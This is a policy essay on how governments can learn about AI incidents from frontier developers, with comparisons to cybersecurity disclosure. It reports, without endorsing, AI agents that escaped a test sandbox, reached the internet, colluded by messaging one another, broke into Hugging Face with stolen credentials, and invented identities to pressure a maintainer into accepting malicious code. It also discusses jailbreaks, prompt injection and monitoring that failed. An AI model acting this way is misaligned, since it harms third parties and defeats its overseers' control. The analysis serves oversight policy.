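# How governments can handle AI incidents when AI companies hold the expertise, and what cybersecurity agencies learned from the same problem

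## What government needs to know when an AI system goes wrong, and who knows it

An AI incident occurs when an AI system causes harm or exceeds the limits its operator set. The government may then have to stop the damage, warn others who are exposed, find the cause and decide whether anyone should be held responsible. This is harder with the most capable systems, because a few companies, known as frontier developers, train them and employ most of the people who understand them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cybersecurity agencies have had a similar problem since the late 1980s, because the company that made the faulty software, or the independent researcher who found the flaw, usually knows more about it than the officials who have to respond.

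### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands and pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it, and between July 11 and July 13 they searched parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure for material that might help them pass the test.

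Hugging Face was the first to notice the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish. The company had caught it that week with its own AI-assisted monitoring, closed the way in, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Its log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions let it reconstruct within hours what had happened on its own machines, but it could not tell whose agents had carried out the intrusion. It considered two possibilities for the model behind them, both of which assumed an attacker and were wrong: a commercial model that somebody had tricked out of its safeguards, or one that anybody can download and run.

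The two companies found the answer by comparing evidence, according to a technical report OpenAI published on August 26. On July 17, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged odd behavior by agents inside OpenAI's network, but at first nobody at OpenAI connected it with the news from Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and that its evidence included both the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's account of this exchange mentions no government agency.

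OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. Hugging Face published a forensic timeline on July 27, covering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Even the basic question of who detected what took a month to settle. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had not noticed it until after the FBI had been told, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The dates in the August report support Reuters' account. OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alarm, but only eleven days after the agents first reached the internet and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident. The agents' later activity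 inside OpenAI triggered that alarm.

There had been earlier signs that only people at OpenAI could have seen. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and saw them passing messages to one another when they were meant to work alone. An alert on June 27 led responders to the same series of cybersecurity tests, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert, on July 5, led OpenAI to take a compromised system offline, but testing resumed two days later. The leaders who handled that alert did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. One team had information that another needed, so an official who telephoned OpenAI would not have found a single well-informed party.

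### What officials could not find out

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation soon after the July 21 announcement, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, which drew on Reuters. How much he learned is not public. Congress had less information. On July 31, the chairman and the senior minority member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted. The letter's footnotes cite only OpenAI's blog post and articles in Reuters, WIRED and Business Insider.

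Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked for the logs on August 10. OpenAI replied on August 31, pointing mostly to what it and others had already published. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) listed what was still missing: the logs, the task text and scoring incentives OpenAI gave the models, the number of times its models had reached the internet without authorization, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. Casar is a critic of the company and had already called for an investigation into its culpability. That is a reason to discount the letter's tone somewhat, but the list should be discounted less, because Arnold and Llerena (2026) had drawn up a very similar one in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, while saying that they meant no criticism of OpenAI. State laws arguably did not require OpenAI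 to report the incident, and Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien concluded in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that what policymakers and the public learn depends for now on voluntary disclosure.

The missing items are of different kinds, and they were not all in the same hands.

| What a responder needs | What it helps to settle | Who held it in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the victim's systems | What the intruder did and what it touched | Hugging Face |
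| The agents' transcripts and the developer's logs | Which model acted, what reasoning came before each step, who else was affected | OpenAI |
| Model weights (the trained model itself) | Whether the behavior recurs, and under what conditions | OpenAI, under lock |
| Prompts and scoring rules | Whether the instructions pushed the agents toward the behavior | OpenAI |
| Test conditions | Which safeguards were off, and how strong the barriers were | OpenAI |
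| Past similar events | Whether this was a freak or part of a pattern | OpenAI, spread across teams |

Existing cybersecurity practice handles the victim's logs well. Hugging Face could learn from them what to repair, but nobody could have learned from them why the incident happened, because the reason turned out to lie in the test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. When a task looked impossible, the agents kept going and tried steadily riskier ways around it. A responder with only the intrusion log would look for a criminal instead of looking for other tests with unsolvable tasks and long time limits.

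Prompts matter for a related reason. Arnold and Llerena, drawing on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, point out that the significance of a break-in depends on whether strong pressure in the instructions produced it or it emerged more or less by itself. Governments would learn much more from the second case about what to expect from these models in ordinary use.

Other victims also depended on OpenAI to learn that they had been affected. On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners. Its August report still identifies one of the affected firms only as "Organization 1."

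Outsiders came closest to the full evidence when OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to its offices to study how the agents had behaved. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three spent six days there and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and some 1.2 million entries from the channel the agents had used to communicate. This was too much for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents read it. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the channel, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had given no such figures in its July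 announcement.

The investigators' access had limits that a public investigator would probably not accept. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators reported that this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not examine the warning signs from May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. They could not run the model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. They worked from data that OpenAI selected, starting with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI provided a much fuller set on the third visit, after the investigators had raised the limitations of the first set and substantially revised their findings. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of their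 reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

In a British case the following month, knowledge was divided differently. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on August 4 that agents had taken 17 unsanctioned actions during its own cybersecurity tests. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. IST judged the institute's report the most comprehensive of that summer's disclosures. This is roughly as expected, since the government had designed the tests and kept the records, though it still did not know how the companies had trained the models.

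### Sharing, reporting and response

Much of the argument over how government should get this knowledge depends on three terms that people often use interchangeably: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them by timing, direction and purpose. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

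Information sharing is the exchange of safety or threat knowledge among companies, researchers and government. It is usually voluntary, runs in all directions, and continues whether or not anything has gone wrong. Its aim is to help everyone learn and to prevent some incidents. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities.

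In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a government authority that a defined event has happened, normally within a fixed period afterward. Information goes only from the company to the authority, so that the authority knows about the event and can exercise oversight. The law may require a report, but a company can also file one voluntarily.

Incident response means containing an incident, repairing the damage and finding the cause. It happens in real time and under pressure, and who talks to whom depends on the case. OpenAI and Hugging Face were doing incident response when they compared stolen credentials on July 20, while Hugging Face's message to law enforcement was closer to a report.

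The Forum would reserve formal reports for serious events and leave lesser anomalies to voluntary sharing. It argues that too many minor reports would obscure the important ones. The argument has some merit, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. The June 27 alert at OpenAI also complicates this division, because it seemed minor to the people who handled it.

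### What counts as an incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, contains the first US federal definitions made for this kind of event. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and similar systems defend their networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. NIST, the federal standards agency, took part through a center that tests AI models and develops standards for them. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

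The new name follows President Trump's habit of calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence," which The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reported. Federal documents now use the phrase for advanced AI. The October document defines an "SI agent" as any system that can take in information, interact with its surroundings and act on its own toward a given goal, so the phrase does not imply a machine that outthinks people.

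The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. The definition does not require harm to an outsider. This is a change from May, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from NIST and the center, proposed a working category of "AI-induced incidents" that required harm.

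A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident is one that an AI system causes. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its payment system and the agent, unprompted, sends money without authority. A security team looking for an intruder would find none, but this is still a control incident, and the agencies list unauthorized transactions among their examples. The July events were both a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. Investigators of a control incident have to look to the developer or operator for evidence, because the cause lies largely in how the agent was trained, instructed and confined.

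A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. On May 8, an agent in training at OpenAI tried and failed to reach the internet from an environment that barred access, which seems to fit the definition. The successful attempts later that month look like control incidents, and they happened seven weeks before anyone outside the company had heard of the problem.

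### Helper and enforcer

The Trump administration has given the job of coordinating all this to a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its joint leaders are the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Trump announced it on October 4 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Part of its work is to carry out an accord with six frontier developers, and Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, wrote that it may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself on safety and security. But the task force also told the companies to report incidents and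 warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

To contain an AI incident and learn its cause, an agency needs the company to share its logs, explain its tests and perhaps run its model again on request. This need for cooperation conflicts with enforcement, because the same government may then have to sue the company, fine it or restrict what it does, and the best evidence may be what the company handed over while it was helping.

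Legal liability became a concern for both officials and OpenAI within weeks of the July disclosure. IST noted that a group of state attorneys general had instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, which is what prosecutors do when they may bring a case. In an August 10 letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked for the logs and, in the same passage, raised OpenAI's possible negligence. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, and the security firm CrowdStrike worked on the investigation as an expert retained to assist them. Companies often arrange breach investigations this way, partly because it can keep some findings under legal privilege and so out of a regulator's reach. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing loses its value quickly once participants fear that it will expose them to penalties. Officials also have a reason to hold back if they expect to need a company's engineers during the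 next incident, because pressing the company hard over the last one risks losing that help.

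## Four views of how government should get the knowledge it lacks

All four camps accept that frontier developers know things about their models that officials do not, but they disagree about how government should get that knowledge. The industry wants companies to share it voluntarily, while several policy lawyers and researchers want to require them to share it. A third camp wants government to hire people who can find out for themselves, and a fourth wants to protect the independent researchers who test models from outside. Most of these arguments predate the July incident, which each camp can cite in support of its view.

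### Cooperation by consent

Officials often cannot tell what a company has left out. If an engineer notices that a new model keeps probing the limits of its test environment, outsiders will learn of it only if someone at the company decides to tell them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore puts trust first. In its issue brief of May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, it described sharing as reciprocal, with participants contributing because they expect to learn something in return.

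1. Companies speak candidly only to people they trust to use the information for safety.
2. They share less once they fear that sharing will bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss.
3. Broad or vague reporting rules produce so many reports, and such inconsistent ones, that officials miss the ones that matter.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts formal reporting of serious events but wants it kept separate from everyday information sharing. If briefing an agency about a worrying test result could trigger a legal duty to report, a company's lawyers would advise against the briefing, and the agency would lose an early warning. The Forum also wants lawmakers to write their definitions with input from the companies that must apply them. Otherwise, companies will interpret vague terms differently, and nobody will be able to compare the results.

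Another concern is that short deadlines may force a company to report a cause before it has found one. OpenAI's first public account of the July incident lends this some support, because it included a doubtful claim about who had detected the intrusion. But officials still learned from it whose agents were responsible.

The Forum can point to its members' exchange of safety information as evidence that consent works. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* credits the exchange with helping the firms improve their models' security. Government does not yet take part, and outsiders know little about it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit's work grading AI companies, calls the details of the exchange's implementation and use unclear.

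J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said the July incident should end the "illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight." The industry's written position is more modest than that. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting, and did not offer its own channel as a replacement. Branch's criticism still applies to near-misses and early signs of trouble, which the Forum would mostly leave to voluntary channels.

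### A legal duty to report

Arnold and Llerena start from the same fear of consequences and draw the opposite conclusion. OpenAI published a summary of what its agents had done and then received letters from members of Congress and a demand from state attorneys general to preserve its records. A company that had a similar event and kept quiet would have received neither. The case for compulsion has these premises:

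4. Frontier developers have reasons to keep serious events to themselves, so government will miss many of them unless the law requires a report.
5. Companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that stay silent, so a voluntary system punishes the most open ones.
6. Nobody can list in advance everything officials will need to know about an event, so they need the power to investigate afterward.

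Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who later studied the July transcripts, has said that companies are most likely to keep an incident hidden when it stays inside their own systems, because they feel more pressure to disclose one that harms someone else. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes his remark. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

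Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, even if it has caused no harm. Companies would report surprising behavior, advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures, including for models that the public cannot yet use. Arnold and Llerena also object to legal definitions that depend on whether a model "deceived" its developer, because a company may not be able to determine this without the inquiry that the report is meant to start.

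Since the useful categories will change, Arnold and Llerena want legislators to give an agency narrow rulemaking authority, the power to fill in and revise the details of a law. An event that was alarming in 2026 may be routine and well understood by 2028, and the agency could then stop asking for reports of it. To keep the burden low, they would have a company send a brief notice first and the details later when a full report would get in the way of containing the damage. The law would protect confidential information and could let companies combine and anonymize some reports.

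*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the most complete design. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case," a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the power grid, then discovers a customer using it to plan such an attack. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate the emergency response, examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and order all relevant developers to change their safety procedures.

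This definition spares the staff on duty a hard judgment. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega points out that a response team with no expert on, say, water systems might not know whether an event qualifies. A claim written down beforehand is easier to check. Ortega acknowledges that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. But the agency would need people able to judge them. The proposal also covers only models already open to the public, though Ortega notes it could in principle extend to internal ones.

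Ortega defends each part by showing that other dangerous industries are already subject to it. Airlines must notify US accident investigators immediately. Laboratories have 24 hours to report certain escapes of genetically engineered organisms. In 2024, a nuclear plant's operator told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no threat of a meltdown. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the commission stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant. These examples are good evidence that companies can report near-misses routinely. They are weaker evidence that a duty to report works by itself, since nuclear operators need the commission's license to run a plant and the commission employs engineers who understand reactors.

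By late August 2026, Arnold was saying that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient." The remark came at an event co-hosted by LawAI (2026), where Arnold works, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had announced serious containment failures within a few weeks of each other. A defender of consent could argue that the same announcements show voluntary reporting works, because three companies reported failures. It is hard to tell which reading is right without knowing how many incidents went unannounced.

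### Expertise of the government's own

A third group worries more about what happens after a report arrives. Its members do not usually oppose a duty to report, and several want one, but they expect it to disappoint if the people who receive the reports cannot understand them.

7. A report is worth little to an agency that cannot assess it and act on it.
8. Companies can report only what their own monitoring catches, so somebody outside has to be able to check.
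9. The US government does not yet have enough of the people, money and access that this takes.

The invited investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits to read the July transcripts. The federal testing center, now CAISSI, received roughly $10 million a year from Congress, according to CNAS. The exercise would have used about 4 percent of that. CNAS put UK AISI's budget at about $88 million, with priority access to more than $2 billion worth of national computing facilities. CNAS and two other think tanks have recommended between $59 million and $100 million a year for the American center.

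Money is the easiest part of the problem to measure, but probably not the whole problem. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* found that the federal government had lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee trends that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted. The institute has close ties to President Trump's movement, so the administration's critics are not alone in making this complaint. In October 2026, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

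Outside checking is needed because of how developers detect problems. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* described current detection as a mixture of tests before release and monitoring by the developers, with limited validation by independent evaluators. A reporting law does not help when a developer's monitoring misses an incident, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm eleven days late. CNAS would therefore have companies report on their monitoring systems and internal security as well as on incidents.

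An expert who sees only released models will also be out of date. CNAS estimated that in early 2026 developers' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure*, written after the July incident, called for regulators with technical expertise who would monitor development inside the companies rather than run a single check before release.

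Few advocates expect the government to hire everyone it needs. A coalition asked for a federal inquiry into the July incident "with the support of independent auditors," according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI policy leaders urge Trump administration to investigate OpenAI security incident*. Arnold and Llerena also expect agencies to rely on outside auditors to some extent. Using auditors makes scarce expertise go further, but the concern about independence then applies to the auditor instead of the developer. OpenAI, for example, chose who would study the July transcripts.

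Even a government with excellent engineers would need the developer's consent or a legal power to get information that only the developer has. UK AISI ran its own tests but lacked the companies' knowledge of how they had trained the models.

### Legal protection for outsiders

Academics, nonprofit staff and hobbyists have found many of the known flaws in AI models, often by getting a model to do something its developer forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the companies' own rules discourage this work. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to expose its weaknesses.) The argument runs as follows:

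10. Neither a company's staff nor a government's testers will find every flaw in models that hundreds of millions of people use.
11. Independent researchers hold back because a company can close their accounts or sue them.
12. A promise to do neither would bring more of them forward, without giving cover to people who misuse models.

Developers prohibit most attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and their terms of service make little allowance for research. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They also wrote that these restrictions led researchers to choose milder problems than the ones that worried them, tell only a few friends what they had found, or delay publishing. Companies run access programs for researchers, but they choose who gets in, and applicants who knew nobody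 at the company might never hear back.

Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbors for researchers who act in good faith and follow set disclosure rules. One would protect against lawsuits and the other against account suspension. They argue that this would not help malicious users, who could not later show that they had followed the rules. Their evidence that fear suppresses research comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone too discouraged to try, so it cannot show how much work is missing.

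Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found the situation little better for people who discover a "jailbreak," a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. They wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one. For the most dangerous subjects, both companies made researchers sign nondisclosure agreements, graded findings against unpublished criteria, and barred outside disclosure without permission. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that got its model to give guidance on chemical weapons, and received only an automated reply.

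As Barton-Cooper and Gleave read them, these contracts can keep a researcher from ever telling officials about a flaw, or telling another developer whose model has the same one. They want exceptions for both and, in the longer run, an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and the relevant agencies at the same time. They also suspect that fear of liability explains some of the silence, since a written warning could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. This resembles the industry's argument that penalties make companies less willing to share information, except that here liability would make them less willing to receive it.

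Outside researchers cannot test a model without access to it. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to released systems, but OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage in July. Protecting outside researchers would do more to reveal weaknesses in models people already use than to warn officials about upcoming ones.

### Where the views conflict

Most advocates combine two or more of these positions. CNAS supports mandatory reporting and more money for federal testing. It would also extend the 2015 Act, a US law that protects companies when they share data on cyber threats, to cover AI risks. Arnold and Llerena want confidentiality rules, expert agencies and outside auditors as well as the reporting duty they propose. The Frontier Model Forum says that a reporting mandate does not create the ability to respond, and that the two should develop together. A safe harbor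 for researchers is compatible with every other proposal.

The two sides disagree mainly about how compulsion affects candor. Both sides think companies fear consequences, but the industry would reduce the penalties for companies that disclose incidents, while advocates of a duty to report would penalize companies that don't. A legislature could do both by requiring a notice and restricting how prosecutors and regulators may use it. That would weaken the industry's objection but not remove it, because officials would still learn from the notice where to look.

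One episode suggests that pressure does not always make companies more secretive. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government reportedly caused access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to be suspended within days of its launch because of concern about its hacking abilities. Anthropic then opened a channel where anyone could report hacking-related jailbreaks without signing a nondisclosure agreement, while its channel for weapons-related jailbreaks stayed restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference, but one company's response to one severe measure is weak evidence for a general rule.

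The disagreement becomes more concrete when the proposals have to define a reportable event.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Arnold and Llerena | Ortega |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a formal report | A precisely defined event, tied to a threshold or type of harm | An event likely to change officials' view of the risk, even without harm | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case |
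| Near-misses | Mostly voluntary sharing | Report the revealing ones | Report them |
| Deadline | Long enough for proper analysis | Often relaxed; a bare notice first where speed matters | 24 hours |
| Who establishes the cause | Mainly the developer, with outside help | The developer, then investigators and auditors if needed | The agency, with access to the model |

The row on near-misses matters most. Under the industry's proposal, the developer decides whether an early sign is worth reporting, and in June people at OpenAI got that kind of decision wrong. Under the other two, the agency sees more of the signs and has to sort them itself. The case for a broad reporting duty therefore depends on the agency having enough experts. A handful of analysts might well miss the important reports among the rest, as the industry predicts, but a hundred might not.

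### Is cybersecurity a fair comparison?

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from cybersecurity, which has tried voluntary sharing, compulsory reporting, public agencies with their own experts and protection for independent researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think AI should copy cybersecurity. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, based at the Software Engineering Institute, has accepted reports of software flaws, worked with every affected company on a fix and published advisories afterward. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, gives a company time to repair a flaw but does not let it keep the finding secret permanently. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process.

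British officials have reached a similar view, with some caution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, examined the idea in *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they said the new reward programs at OpenAI and Anthropic could help protect AI safeguards the way vulnerability disclosure helps protect ordinary software.

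Governments face much the same institutional conditions in AI as in cybersecurity. Private companies own both AI systems and other software, and they keep the workings secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because attackers would also read the details. Both change so quickly that a description may be wrong within half a year. Ortega prefers nuclear power, aviation and biological research as models, arguing that their worst accidents, like those AI might cause, could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason for the government to take AI incidents seriously, but it is little help in deciding how the government should learn of them. Frontier AI developers work in conditions closer to those of a software company than those of a reactor operator. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, and its operator cannot switch it on without a license.

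Differences in the technology cause more trouble. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a command into a website box meant only for data, such as a name, and the database behind the site carries it out. Programmers learned to keep commands and data apart, and the attack is now rare. Prompt injection looks similar. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV instructing an AI recruiting tool to approve it. But David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a language model receives its instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between them. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the weakness completely, and advises limiting what such a tool can do when it goes wrong.

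Coordinated disclosure depends on the company being able to fix the flaw. A researcher typically waits about 90 days before publishing, to give the company time to do so. If no fix exists by then, publishing helps attackers, but staying silent leaves users unaware of the risk.

*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at Germany's federal cybersecurity office, argues that existing reporting methods are "doomed to fail" for attacks on AI. It gives several reasons besides the shortage of reliable fixes. Experts can share and inspect the faulty part of an ordinary program, but a company may be unable to demonstrate a flaw in its model without revealing the model or its training data. Software databases record which product has which bug, but many attacks work on nearly every AI model, so recording that one model is vulnerable adds little. The cause of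 a flaw may lie in the training data, in a model borrowed from another company or in the surrounding code, and sometimes nobody can prove which.

The number of incidents could also be much larger. An attack on an AI system may work on one query and fail on the next, and attackers may have hundreds of ways to construct it. Bieringer and colleagues expect that reporting procedures that need engineers, lawyers and press officers for every event would soon be overloaded. This supports the industry's warning about too many reports, but the researchers would make reports simple and machine-readable rather than ask for fewer. They think agents add to the problem, because an agent can get into a situation that leads it to behave harmfully without any malicious input. They knew of no reporting procedure that records enough about an agent's surroundings for someone else to reproduce a flaw.

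Bieringer and colleagues nevertheless propose an approach similar to cybersecurity's, with some changes. Companies would release harmful inputs in batches, after a delay, so that everyone can strengthen their defenses together. Where a model must stay secret, its owner would identify the cause of the problem and demonstrate it on a public model. An independent body would check that the demonstration accurately reproduced the problem and conceal whose model had failed. The researchers would rather not give this job to a national government, and cite the 2025 funding scare at MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the main catalog of software flaws with US government money.

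The claim that AI flaws are hard to fix is also open to dispute. Google does not treat jailbreaks like ordinary security bugs because, it has said, fixing them takes long-term work across many disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer can block the known ways around a safeguard without fixing the underlying weakness.

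The comparison with cybersecurity is also weaker for control incidents, which involve no attacker. Bieringer and colleagues deal only with incidents caused by attacks, as does most cybersecurity practice. Companies that share threat data pass on an intruder's internet addresses, tools and habits so that others can look for the same intruder. After July, the useful warning for other developers was about a test design that combined unsolvable tasks with long time limits. Cybersecurity's sharing systems were not designed to carry that kind of information. A firm that reports a break-in is usually the victim, but a developer that reports a control incident is reporting something its own product did. Developers are therefore likely to fear penalties more than firms that report breaches have in the past.

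The small number of AI developers makes incident reports harder to anonymize, but it also makes it easier for government to keep in close contact with each company. Thousands of firms suffer cyberattacks, so an agency can publish combined figures without exposing any one of them. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and a reader could often guess which of them had sent an anonymous report. But an official could know the responders at all six by name, and an agency could station inspectors at each company, as the nuclear regulator does at each plant.

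The comparison with cybersecurity is weakest on evidence. When Microsoft disputes a flaw in Windows, a researcher or an agency can buy a copy and test it, and the victim of an intrusion has its own logs. In the July incident, the victim's logs were not enough, and even the investigators OpenAI invited could not run the model that had done most of the damage. Cybersecurity agencies have long experience persuading companies to admit to flaws, but they have seldom had to investigate a product that only its maker could run.

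## Do companies tell the government in time when no law makes them?

Cybersecurity agencies relied for decades on companies choosing to report break-ins. Two episodes from that period support opposite conclusions about how well this worked.

In December 2020, the security company FireEye announced that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into its network and stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defenses. Within a week, it traced the break-in to tampered updates of software made by SolarWinds. Several US government departments ran the same software, and the hackers had been inside some of them for months. The government had not detected the intrusions, and no general federal law required FireEye to report its own.

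One voluntary report can therefore be very valuable, but FireEye's case is poor evidence of how often companies make one. FireEye sold intrusion detection, so it could spot things that most victims would miss, and its customers needed to know that somebody might use the stolen tools on them. Thousands of other organizations had installed the tampered updates, and the public would not know if any of them noticed something odd and kept quiet. FireEye was also a victim, while a frontier developer whose agent breaks into another company is more like SolarWinds, whose product let the hackers in and which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued.

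The other episode involves Hive, a ransomware group that locked its victims' files and demanded payment for the key. The FBI spent about seven months secretly inside Hive's network, where it could see who the victims were. When the FBI shut the network down in January 2023, its director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20 percent of the victims had gone to law enforcement.

Figures like this are rare because an agency usually knows only about the victims who call. In this case, the FBI could count the rest from the attackers' side. But the figure covers only one gang, and some of its victims may have kept quiet because they meant to pay. It also doesn't measure how quickly the victims who did report came forward. And it reflects only willingness to report, since a ransomware victim learns of the attack from the ransom note. An AI developer may not know that an incident has happened,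 so developers could report less than a fifth of their incidents even if every developer were honest.

The US government eventually decided that voluntary reports were not enough. Concerns after SolarWinds and a later attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel network led to CIRCIA, the 2022 law that makes reporting compulsory for critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that, as of November 10, 2026, the rule that would put the law into effect was still waiting for White House review.

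### The AI incidents of 2026

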